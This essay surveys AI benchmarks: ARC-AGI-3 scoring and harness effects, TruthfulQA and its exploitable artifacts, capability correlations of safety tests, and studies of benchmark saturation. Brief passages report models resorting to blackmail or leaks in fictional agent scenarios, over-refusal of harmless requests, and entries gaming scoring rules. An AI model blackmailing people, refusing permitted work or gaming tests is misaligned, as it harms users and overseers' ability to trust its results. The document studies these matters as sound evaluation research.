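The foundation published 25 games and kept 110 secret. Following the conclusion about hidden tasks, it made the secret games harder than the public ones and made most of them work differently. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every secret one.

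The score finally included a form of efficiency. In a preview contest in 2025, the two best entries had explored as many actions as possible in the hope of stumbling on a win. The designers therefore counted actions. If a typical successful human player needs h actions for a level and the AI needs a, the AI's score for that level is:

Level score = (h / a)²

An AI that beats the human figure can earn slightly more than 100% for a level, up to a cap. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights are 1/15, 2/15 and so on up to 5/15. In this invented example, an AI completes three levels.

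| Level | Human actions | AI actions | Level score | Contribution to the game score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 9% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 40 | Failed | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 50 | Not reached | 0% | 0% |

The AI gets 11.8% for the game, although it completed more than half of the levels. A low score can therefore mean that a system fails levels or that it completes them in many actions. The rule counts only actions, so a model can compute for any length of time between them without lowering its score.

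The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games. This means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, not that a typical person finishes them all. OpenAI later estimated that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok 4.20 0.1%. A model that completed only the first level of each five-level game, as efficiently as a person, would have scored 6.7%. The next models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also scored below 1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that ARC Prize studied 160 games played by these two models and traced their failures to three kinds of reasoning error.

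### The dispute over the harness

The harness, the software around a model during a test, also affected these scores. The foundation had decided to give models as little help as possible on its official leaderboard because it wanted to measure their intelligence, not the ingenuity of people who wrote software for the games.

The foundation had some evidence for this policy. A team at Duke University had built a harness using three of the public games, and Claude Opus 4.6 was tested with and without it on two others. The harness raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of TR87, but on BP35 the model scored 0% either way. The foundation concluded that such harnesses don't carry over to unfamiliar games. The results only partly support this, because the harness did carry over to TR87.

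But a test can't avoid having a harness, since some software has to decide what the model sees and remembers. In July 2026 OpenAI objected to how the official harness did this. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only a record of its moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest parts too.

OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that keeping the reasoning and summarising old material instead of deleting it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model also wrote about a sixth as much text. Its score on the official leaderboard, which uses hidden games, was 7.8%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but its argument was sound, because the two settings contained no strategies for playing the games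 and OpenAI used them in its ordinary products too.

In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, on hidden games using two harnesses. The standard one let the model carry forward notes it chose to keep, while the other, the Provider Adapter, used OpenAI's own system for preserving reasoning. These are some of the results from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
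| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two usually quoted figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different reasoning settings, but the gap is large in every row. With the Provider Adapter, the amount of reasoning before each action hardly affected the score. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported the 99.9% figure and described the benchmark as saturated.

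ARC Prize now publishes both scores because it says they measure different things. The standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory its developer designed for it. The second score seems more relevant to Chollet's original question of how efficiently a system learns from experience. A system that loses its conclusions after every move has less to learn from, whereas human testers could remember what they had been thinking.

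The harness doesn't explain most of the progress, though. On the official leaderboard, OpenAI's models went from 0.4% for GPT-5.5 to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra within months. But the harness does make the launch scores hard to interpret. Some of what looked like poor reasoning in the spring may have been forgetting that the harness forced on the models, and nobody has published a measurement of how much.

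With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This contradicted the designers' prediction that action efficiency would keep separating humans from AI, because an AI that eventually solved a game would still need much more exploration. ARC Prize now thinks that the leading models either fail to understand a game or, once they understand it, play about as efficiently as people.

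The designers did not conclude that Astra had general intelligence. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* quotes Knoop as writing that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and it had already said at launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove general intelligence. Keeping the games hidden makes it unlikely that Astra had memorised solutions, but it doesn't rule out practice on large numbers of similar games, which is how the designers think developers had weakened the earlier tests.

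### The 2026 results and a test of invention

According to Faisal, ARC Prize announced on 4 December 2026 that four teams had passed 85% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%, compared with 24% for the previous year's winner. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Chen received the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, but the $700,000 grand prize for that test remains unclaimed.

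Commercial models, which aren't subject to the contest's computing limits, did better still on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the Provider Adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest standard score, 81.2%. Gemini was far behind GPT-6.2 Astra with the standard harness but almost level with it when both used their own memory systems.

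One leading contest entry shows how far the methods had moved since 2020. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open language model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit the contest's hardware. For ARC-AGI-2, several copies of the model independently wrote and tested programs for a puzzle, and another step revised their answers. For ARC-AGI-3, the model tested guesses about the rules with a few actions at a time and kept files of what it had confirmed or ruled out. The system scored 87.22% and 75.56% on the public leaderboards.

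Frieder attributes this to many complementary choices rather than any single component. The result is mixed for a contest meant to produce new ideas. The system tests hypotheses and learns from feedback, much as Chollet had hoped, but it depends on a large general-purpose model, the product of the kind of research he wanted people to look beyond. Smaller systems also progressed. Faisal mentions a 76-million-parameter model, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard.

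The contest also rewarded work on harnesses, which the foundation had excluded from its official leaderboard. The first paper prize went to Alexis Fox, who co-wrote the Duke harness, and her colleagues. Their method gives a model a complete record of what it has seen and done, and lets it search that record with code.

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will test whether AI can create new ideas, not just apply known ones. This would be a considerable change from the first three tests, in which the designers could check answers exactly and chose tasks that were easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Most people don't find invention easy, and a designer can't write down the right answer in advance when the task is to come up with something new.

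## Truthfulness and safety tests: what rose with general ability

ARC's designers wanted to measure general ability, but designers of safety tests usually want to measure something else, such as whether a model tells the truth or refuses to help a criminal. If scores on such a test rise with general ability, a developer can improve them just by building a more capable model. When TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, came out in 2021, the largest models did worst on it. By 2024, its scores closely followed general ability.

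### Falsehoods that models learn from people

Language models make false statements for different reasons. When GPT-3 gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123 (it is 152,643), it had not learned multiplication well enough, and a larger model would probably do better. But a model that has learned its training text well may answer that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, because people often write that it does. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) called such answers imitative falsehoods. They expected larger models to produce more of them, and wanted to measure a problem that size alone was unlikely to solve.

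For TruthfulQA, Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception, on subjects from health and law to conspiracy theories. They tried their first questions on the largest GPT-3 model and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. With this experience, they wrote the other 380 without trying them on the model.

Models answered in full sentences, and the designers judged the answers. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so a model could get a perfect truthfulness score by always saying "No comment". The designers therefore also judged whether each answer was informative. A person with internet access gave truthful answers to 94% of the questions, and answers that were both truthful and informative to 87%. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, gave truthful answers to 58%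 and answers that were both truthful and informative to 21%.

These are the results for GPT-3 models of different sizes with the standard prompt.

| Parameters | True | Informative | True and informative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

Larger models gave fewer true answers overall, but the last column shows no such decline among informative answers, of which about 20% were true for the smallest model and 19% for the largest. The small models often avoided falsehood by saying something irrelevant. When asked about the smashed mirror, the smallest one explained that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light. Evasiveness doesn't explain the whole trend, however, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where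 a model can't avoid the question.

The filtering could also have produced the trend, since it removed questions that the largest GPT-3 model got right. To check this, Lin and colleagues turned a set of questions into ordinary trivia by changing one to three words in each. Larger models did better on these, so the style of the questions did not cause their errors on the originals. The trend also appeared in another family of models, which the designers had not used for filtering.

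### How training reversed the trend

Lin and colleagues doubted that making GPT-3 five times larger would make it much more truthful. They recommended training models to do something other than imitate text from the web, and companies soon did. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on people's preferences between answers, and gave another model, WebGPT, a search engine. Anthropic trained a model to behave as if every conversation began with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers.

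These models did better on TruthfulQA. In a later appendix, Lin and colleagues report that multiple-choice scores had begun to rise with size again among the largest InstructGPT and Anthropic models. Without the special training, Anthropic's model still scored lower as its size increased, which is good evidence that the training had changed the trend. The rise was very slow at first. A straight-line extrapolation put an InstructGPT model with 10²⁰ parameters at only 48%, compared with 95% for a person.

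Lin and colleagues correctly expected faster progress in practice. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance on a revised version of the test. By then even base models, which have only learned to predict text, seemed to improve with size. But chat models, which get further training, did substantially better on TruthfulQA than base models with similar scores on tests such as MMLU and MATH. Developers had therefore made models more truthful by training them differently, which was at least part of what the designers wanted.

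### Finding the answer without the question

In the original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a model rated the likelihood of each answer separately. Other researchers later gave models all the answers at once, which let the models compare them. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja of Google DeepMind showed that simple rules could then pick many of the right answers without using the question.

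One rule was to eliminate any answer that implies another. If "Yes, Jesus turned water into wine" is true, then so is "Yes, water can be turned into wine". Only one option can be right, so the answer about Jesus must be wrong. Another rule was to pick the odd one out. If several options describe accidents that happen to people who stare at their reflection in a lake, and one says that nothing happens, the rule picks that one. This rule worked because the designers had written many false answers that were paraphrases of one another, which helped people grade free-form answers.

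Turner and Kurzeja calculated that the two rules together could reach 79.6% accuracy on the questions they studied, compared with 22.4% for random guessing. A program that used a language model to apply the rules reached 66.6%.

TruthfulQA's designers responded with a version that pairs one true answer with one false answer of similar length and form. Evans and colleagues found that models performed similarly on the old and new versions, and concluded that models had probably not exploited the flaw much. One of their arguments was that if the extra options had given useful clues, capable models would have done better on the old version, whereas nearly all did better on the new one. This argument is weak because random guessing scores 50% on the new version and about 22% on the old one, so a model could have used the clues and still scored higher on the new version.

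The revision also left some artifacts. *Judging by the cover* (2026) describes a simple classifier that uses only six features of an answer, such as its length, its hedging and whether it opens with a negation. Without the question, it distinguished true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time. As in SNLI, negation was the strongest clue, but here it was a sign of a true answer. A quarter of the true answers opened with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Removing 314 of the 790 pairs reduced the classifier's accuracy to 52.2%. The ranking of 14 open models hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.915), which suggests that the ranking hadn't depended much on these clues.

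### A score for general ability

Even a version of TruthfulQA without artifacts could mainly measure how much a model knows. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) developed a way to check this and applied it to many safety tests, calling the result for each test its capabilities correlation.

They began with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each test of general ability. Their main analysis used 26 chat models and 12 tests, including MMLU, GSM8K and MATH. They rescaled every column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test would dominate just because its scores were more spread out.

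Next they calculated the table's first principal component. This is a set of weights, one for each test, chosen so that the weighted sums of the models' scores differ as much as possible. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1, or larger weights would always win.) If most of the tests rank the models similarly, the weighted sum captures what the tests have in common. It accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. If Bᵢⱼ is model i's rescaled score on test j and wⱼ is the weight of that test:

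Capabilities scoreᵢ = Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ × wⱼ

Finally, they compared the models' order by capabilities score with their order on a safety test, after reversing any scale on which a high number meant danger. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With n models and no ties, it is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The table below applies the method to four invented models. Higher numbers are better or safer.

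| | Maths | Knowledge | Capabilities score | Truthfulness | Resisting jailbreaks | Avoiding flattery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model K | 10% | 40% | −1.84 | 35% | 50% | 90% |
| Model L | 30% | 50% | −0.76 | 45% | 80% | 75% |
| Model M | 50% | 80% | 1.21 | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Model N | 70% | 70% | 1.40 | 60% | 65% | 60% |
| Capabilities correlation | | | | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |

With only two ability tests that tend to agree, both weights are 0.707. Model K is 1.34 standard deviations below average in maths and 1.26 below average in knowledge, so its capabilities score is 0.707 × (−1.34 − 1.26) = −1.84. Only Models M and N rank differently on truthfulness than on capabilities, by one place each, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

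A developer could probably raise a model's truthfulness score by making the model more capable in general. This would not help against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and would probably make flattery worse.

### Which tests followed ability

Ren and colleagues counted correlations below 0.4 as low. For comparison, two tests of general ability had an average correlation of 0.675 with each other. These are some of their results for chat models.

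| Test | Intended property | Capabilities correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, for experiments on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| Adversarial NLI | Valid inference on items written to fool models | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Not repeating misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
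| GPQA | Answering hard science questions, for experiments on supervising AI | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes common in the US | 0.29 |
| TAP | Resisting jailbreaks written by another model | −0.43 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
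| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the tests they examined correlated closely with general ability. Scores on many also correlated with training compute (0.83 for TruthfulQA). Hendrycks, who suggested the study, had co-designed some of the tests that came out badly, including ETHICS, and some that came out well, including WMDP.

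Tests with similar aims could differ widely in how closely their scores tracked general ability. Scores on ImageNet-A had a correlation of 0.98 with ordinary ImageNet accuracy, while robustness to small pixel changes had a correlation of −0.42. In the social bias test BBQ, the capabilities correlation was −0.37 for questions that give too little information to answer and 0.77 for questions that give enough. Ren and colleagues concluded that designers can't tell by argument alone whether a test's scores will track general ability, and have to measure it.

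### Progress that can pass for safety research

Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present gains in general ability as progress on safety. They suggest that companies may do this for publicity and researchers may do it to win grants, and that people may count work as safety research just because a safety team did it. They didn't measure how often any of this happens. A high correlation between safety scores and general ability shows that a developer could present a more capable model as a safer one, but it isn't evidence that anyone did so deliberately.

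Ren and colleagues give an example of a test being misused. BBQ's designers included the questions with enough information as a contrast to the ambiguous ones, but Google DeepMind reported results on these contrast questions as a safety measure for its Gemma models. Ren and colleagues therefore doubt that a designer can prevent misuse by publishing instructions. They point to research on image corruptions, where early scores adjusted for a network's ordinary accuracy but later researchers gradually stopped using them.

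They advise building the adjustment into the scoring rule so that nobody can leave it out. They also want designers to publish the capabilities correlation of every new safety test, to look for safety properties that don't simply improve with ability, and to repeat the check as training methods change. Developers should claim an improvement in safety only if it goes beyond what greater ability would bring.

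### Properties that really improve with ability

One objection is that a more capable model may really be more truthful. Evans and colleagues argue that a good TruthfulQA score requires both background knowledge and a "truthful orientation", a tendency to give the true answer instead of the popular one. If every company trained its models equally well to be truthful, most of the remaining differences in score would come from differences in knowledge.

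Suppose four models, ordered from least to most generally capable, score 20%, 25%, 30% and 35% on a truthfulness test. Their developers then train them not to repeat misconceptions, and every score rises by 50 percentage points. The capabilities correlation is 1 both before and after the training. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that safety training failed or that the test can't detect its effects. A researcher can check both by testing the same model before and after the training.

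Ren and colleagues accept that truthfulness can improve with ability, but think safety researchers should work on problems that will remain as models grow. They also point out that a more capable model may be both more truthful and more dangerous, because it contains more information that would help someone build a weapon. Prioritizing the problems that will remain is reasonable if researchers can predict which ones those are.

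TruthfulQA shows how hard it is to tell which safety problems will go away as models become more capable. In 2021 it would have looked like an ideal safety test, because larger models did worse on it. Three years later, Ren and colleagues listed it among the tests whose scores rose with general ability. Part of the reason was that developers had trained their models to be more truthful. A correlation among finished chat models includes the effects of that training, so it can't show which problems greater ability alone would have solved.

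The criticism of research on supervising AI is also too broad. Ren and colleagues treat GPQA as a measure of scalable oversight and find that its scores rise with general ability. But its makers intended the questions for oversight experiments, which measure how well people do with a model's help. The model's own score can't show that. The correlation is a good reason not to present a high GPQA score as progress on oversight, but not a reason to abandon the experiments.

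### How much the choice of models matters

Correlations from a few dozen models are imprecise. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.29 among 26 independent models is compatible with a true value between about −0.1 and 0.6. For a correlation of 0.81, the range is about 0.6 to 0.9. The uncertainty is probably greater than this, because many of the models come from the same families. The strong correlations in the table are still fairly reliable, but the exact values of the weak ones mean little.

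Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety, or Just Capability?* how misleading a small sample can be. They ran four safety tests for AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one test, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each as safe or unsafe. The correlation between the share of harmless records a model labelled safe and its MMLU score was 0.85 among the first nine models, but 0.16 among 20 models.

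They also thought at first they had found a trade-off between this score and safety on AgentHarm, which measures how far an agent gets with harmful tasks. The correlation was −0.64 among seven models but 0.02 among 18. When they drew groups of seven at random from the 18, a quarter of the groups gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

Among 21 models, those with higher MMLU and GPQA scores were more likely to resort to blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between ability and safety. After the researchers added newer models, the correlation was −0.16 among 40 models, but the results were too uncertain for them to tell whether the relationship had changed.

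### Low correlation is not a sign of quality

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation with general ability doesn't show that a safety test is good. A coin toss has no correlation with general ability, and it measures nothing about safety. R-Judge illustrates why designers shouldn't count a low correlation in a test's favor. The table compares three ways of scoring R-Judge, using figures from Wang and colleagues.

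| R-Judge score | Correlation with MMLU | Highest score for giving the same answer every time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| F1, the official score | 0.76 | 0.69, by always answering "unsafe" |
| Share of harmless records recognised | 0.16 | 1, by always answering "safe" |
| Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of harmless and unsafe records recognised | 0.71 | 0.5, with either answer |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of unsafe records a model catches and the share of its "unsafe" labels that are right. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time, so its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.69. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results, although all five can partly distinguish safe records from unsafe ones.

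A designer who wanted only a low correlation with general ability would choose the share of harmless records that a program correctly identifies, which a program can maximise by never raising an alarm. Balanced accuracy does not reward this, but it correlates strongly with MMLU. Recognising danger takes some understanding, so a good test of it may well correlate with general ability.

Ren and colleagues recommend measuring calibration with a metric similar to the expected calibration error (ECE) rather than with Brier scores, because its correlation with accuracy on MMLU was only 0.20, compared with 0.96 for Brier scores. But like the ECE, this metric can give a perfect score to a system that doesn't indicate which of its answers are doubtful.

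Negative correlations also need careful interpretation, because a model can score well on safety by being incompetent. On WMDP, the models that know least about dangerous subjects score best, so a strongly negative correlation was almost inevitable. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared, but it recognised only 4% of R-Judge's harmless records as harmless.

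Agreement with a separate test of the same property is better evidence for a safety test. After adjusting for MMLU and GPQA scores, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a test of resistance to jailbreaks. The estimate comes from 19 models and is uncertain, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure whether a model helps with harmful requests, so their agreement supports interpreting the scores as a measure of that behavior, but not of safety in general.

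### Later studies and changes in practice

The largest later check, by Desai and colleagues, supports part of Ren and colleagues' account. Desai and colleagues found that tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to tests of ability than to other tests in their own category. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the relationship with ability was strongly negative. The main findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

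One of its examples shows that knowledge can lower a safety score. In a fairness test from the DecodingTrust collection, a model uses details such as race, gender and education to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The score falls when the predictions differ between groups. A model with more knowledge of existing inequality may predict larger differences and so appear less fair.

Scores on refusal tests were mostly independent of general ability, but models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A developer could therefore raise a refusal score by making a model too cautious, so a designer needs to test how models respond to both harmful and harmless requests.

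Researchers who study benchmarks have taken up some of these ideas. Wang and colleagues adjusted their comparisons for general ability, and *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report what AI can do, names "Safetywashing" as the closest precedent for its method. Some catalogues now list TruthfulQA as a test of knowledge. One example is AIMS's *TruthfulQA-MC*, a Stanford page with results from a popular leaderboard for open models. Ren and colleagues probably had little influence on this, since "Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" had already classified TruthfulQA that way in 2022.

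The companies that build the models show less sign of change. Desai and colleagues found that the only bias result in recent commercial releases is often BBQ's accuracy score, which correlates more strongly with reasoning ability than with other bias tests.

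## Are the cases typical? Studies of many benchmarks

The benchmarks in the seven cases are famous, usually because many researchers used them or because somebody exposed a flaw in them, so they can't show how an ordinary benchmark affects research. Studies of dozens or thousands of benchmarks give a fair idea of how many get used, who makes the popular ones and how long they stay useful. It is much harder to establish how far benchmarks steer research rather than reflect where it was already going.

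### The missing comparison

To measure a benchmark's influence, we would have to compare the field with how it would have developed without the benchmark, which nobody can observe. Suppose the number of papers on recognising mushrooms triples after somebody publishes a mushroom dataset. The dataset may have drawn researchers to the problem. But its designer may have chosen mushrooms because interest was already growing, or a rival might have published a similar dataset a few months later if this one hadn't appeared. The number of papers would be the same in each case.

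Bommasani (2022) mentions this difficulty in *Evaluation for Change* when he discusses the power of tests such as ImageNet. The large studies mostly examine whether people use a benchmark at all, which is easier to study. A benchmark needs users in order to steer research, but their use of it doesn't prove that it steers them.

### Who uses benchmarks, and who makes them

Many benchmarks have few users. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing, using results from Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine learning papers, datasets and scores. Only 51% had results from at least three different dates. The true share is probably higher, because the catalogue included only about a third of the papers that had set records, by the paper's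 estimate.

Ott and colleagues also compared 20 popular datasets with 20 unpopular ones. Of the popular datasets, 35% had their own leaderboard, compared with none of the unpopular ones. Half of the popular datasets had a first or last author from a leading company or university, compared with 20% of the unpopular ones. Contests made no clear difference, since two of the popular datasets and three of the unpopular ones came from a competition. DARPA's tests and the ARC Prize may therefore be exceptions, though 40 datasets are too few to be sure.

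Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, used the same catalogue to find out how concentrated dataset use was. (Bernard Koch later co-wrote the history of benchmarking with Peterson.) For each of 133 tasks, such as face recognition, they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n² × x̄)

Here n is the number of datasets that researchers use for the task, xᵢ is the number of times they use dataset i, and x̄ is the average number of uses. Koch and colleagues multiplied G by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples. The corrected figure is 0 if researchers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they use only one. If they use one dataset 70 times and three others 10 times each, G is 0.45 and the corrected figure is 0.6.

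The median task in 2020 had a coefficient of 0.60, so that example is roughly typical. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues found that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015. The rise was smaller in language processing, where researchers created more of their own datasets.

In another part of the study, Koch and colleagues examined 43,140 uses of datasets and found that twelve institutions had introduced the datasets behind more than half of them. It would have been seven institutions if they had been able to include the popular image sets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They suggest that this concentration gives a few powerful organisations a way to shape the field's agenda, but say that proving it is beyond the scope of their paper. There are also innocent reasons for the concentration, since large datasets are expensive to make and researchers can't compare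 methods unless they share some tests.

The designers of a popular dataset may have little control over how researchers use it. In the median computer vision community, researchers borrowed datasets from another task 71.9% of the time, compared with 27.4% in language processing. Only 7.49% of papers on generating images used datasets made for that purpose. ImageNet's designers wanted to advance object recognition, but a researcher who uses their photographs to train an image generator has a different goal.

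The people who set records are also a select group. Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021), in *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, studied about 2,000 results on 25 benchmarks and grouped researchers into communities by co-authorship and other links. Communities that spanned several institutions, included both universities and companies, and worked on a benchmark for a long time were more likely to improve the record. They caution that this may not hold for less popular benchmarks.

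The European Commission's *AI research* (2021), a summary of that study, adds that the presence of a technology giant such as Google or Microsoft made a community more likely to succeed. It also says that benchmarks affect what researchers do, and that researchers' results prompt designers to make new benchmarks. This happened in the work on questions about images. Designers made each new version of the test in response to what systems had done on the previous one, so neither they nor the other researchers were simply leading.

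### What saturation reveals about steering

If researchers aim at benchmarks, scores should rise quickly and then level off. Ott and colleagues sorted 1,079 histories of record scores by shape. About 43% showed steady growth, 35% showed early gains followed by a plateau, and 22% showed little progress followed by a sudden jump. A plateau can mean that systems have reached the highest possible score, that researchers are stuck, or that they have lost interest.

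Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked more closely at 60 text benchmarks for language models. For each one they took the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, and asked whether the gap was large compared with the statistical uncertainty:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Saturation index = e^(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the gap. The index is close to 1 when the top five models are practically tied. It was at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, a level that Akhtar and colleagues count as high.

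That number depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. Some benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of questions and would hardly ever look saturated by the usual formula, so they replaced the number of questions with its square root. For example, if a test has 900 questions and the scores are 90% and 88%, their method treats it as having 30 questions and gives an index of 0.94. The usual formula would give 0.16. When they tried the usual formula, the order of the benchmarks from most to least saturated stayed similar (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five. The order is therefore more trustworthy than the claim that nearly half are saturated.

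Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, and those with more questions less so. The second result partly follows from how the index is calculated, because more questions mean a smaller standard error. Keeping the test questions secret made no visible difference, but only four of the benchmarks had secret questions, which is too few to draw a firm conclusion.

Akhtar and colleagues suspect that years of optimising for a fixed test push the top scores together, though they don't claim to have shown the cause. General progress could have the same effect. If optimising for the test were the main cause, benchmarks that attract more attention should saturate sooner than neglected ones of the same age. After adjusting for age, they found no significant link between saturation and either citations or appearances in developers' reports (correlations of 0.22 and 0.05). This suggests that the scores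 mostly reflected general progress, but the evidence is mild because they had chosen benchmarks that were already widely used, which left few neglected ones to compare.

### The benchmark lottery

A benchmark can also affect research by determining which method looks best. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) argue that a method needs luck as well as merit, because it has to suit the tasks the field happens to have adopted.

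One example from Dehghani and colleagues is Long Range Arena, which tests how well neural networks handle long inputs. It ranks eleven versions of the transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, by average score over several tasks. The researchers recalculated the ranking with different tasks and identified the models by letters.

| Tasks that count | Winner |
| --- | --- |
| All | B |
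| Classifying texts | L |
| Matching documents | S |
| Working out nested lists of operations | R |
| Classifying images | S |
| Tracing paths in pictures | P |
| All except tracing paths | T |
| All except nested lists | S |

Model B wins overall without being best at any task. If the designers had left out the nested lists, Model S would have won and B would have come third. Researchers might then have built on a different design.

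Dehghani and colleagues did the same with SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, and about 55 models. The 70 possible combinations of four tasks produced six different winners. The choice of tasks therefore affected which of a few good models came first, but it did not put a bad one on top.

They also speculate that GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, might have encouraged work on convolutional networks, a rival to transformers, if it had used other, equally sensible tasks. Seven of its eight tasks require a system to compare pieces of text, which suits transformers. GLUE was used widely enough to have this effect. They checked the papers on improving pretrained language models that had more than 500 citations, and all of them had used GLUE. But transformers had already beaten specialised systems at translation and were easier to scale up, so they might well have become the dominant design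 anyway.

### Hardt's defence of rankings

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems about his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt accepts all the usual complaints about benchmarks, including gaming, artifacts and bias. He argues that benchmarks have worked anyway because the ranking of models often carries over from one dataset to another, even though the scores rarely do.

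The re-collected ImageNet test had shown that networks keep their ranking on new photographs much like the originals. *ImageNot* (2024) tested this on a dataset of noisy web images designed to be as different from ImageNet as possible in everything but size. When the main networks of the ImageNet era were trained on it from scratch, they ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. The paper also reports that a network's accuracy on either dataset was a good predictor of how well it could be adapted to CIFAR-10.

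This is a strong defence of ImageNet as a guide for research, because researchers choosing between two designs need to know which is better but don't need an exact error rate. Companies competed for years to tell similar dog breeds apart, and the winning designs were also better at recognising other things.

The winners did not necessarily have every property a designer might want. Rankings carried over from one test of accuracy to another, but newer networks that made fewer errors were also less well calibrated. Hardt's evidence is also consistent with the benchmark lottery. ImageNot compared successive designs from a whole era on one kind of task, while many of the SuperGLUE models were variants of a single design, and changing the tasks can easily reorder models that are nearly equal.

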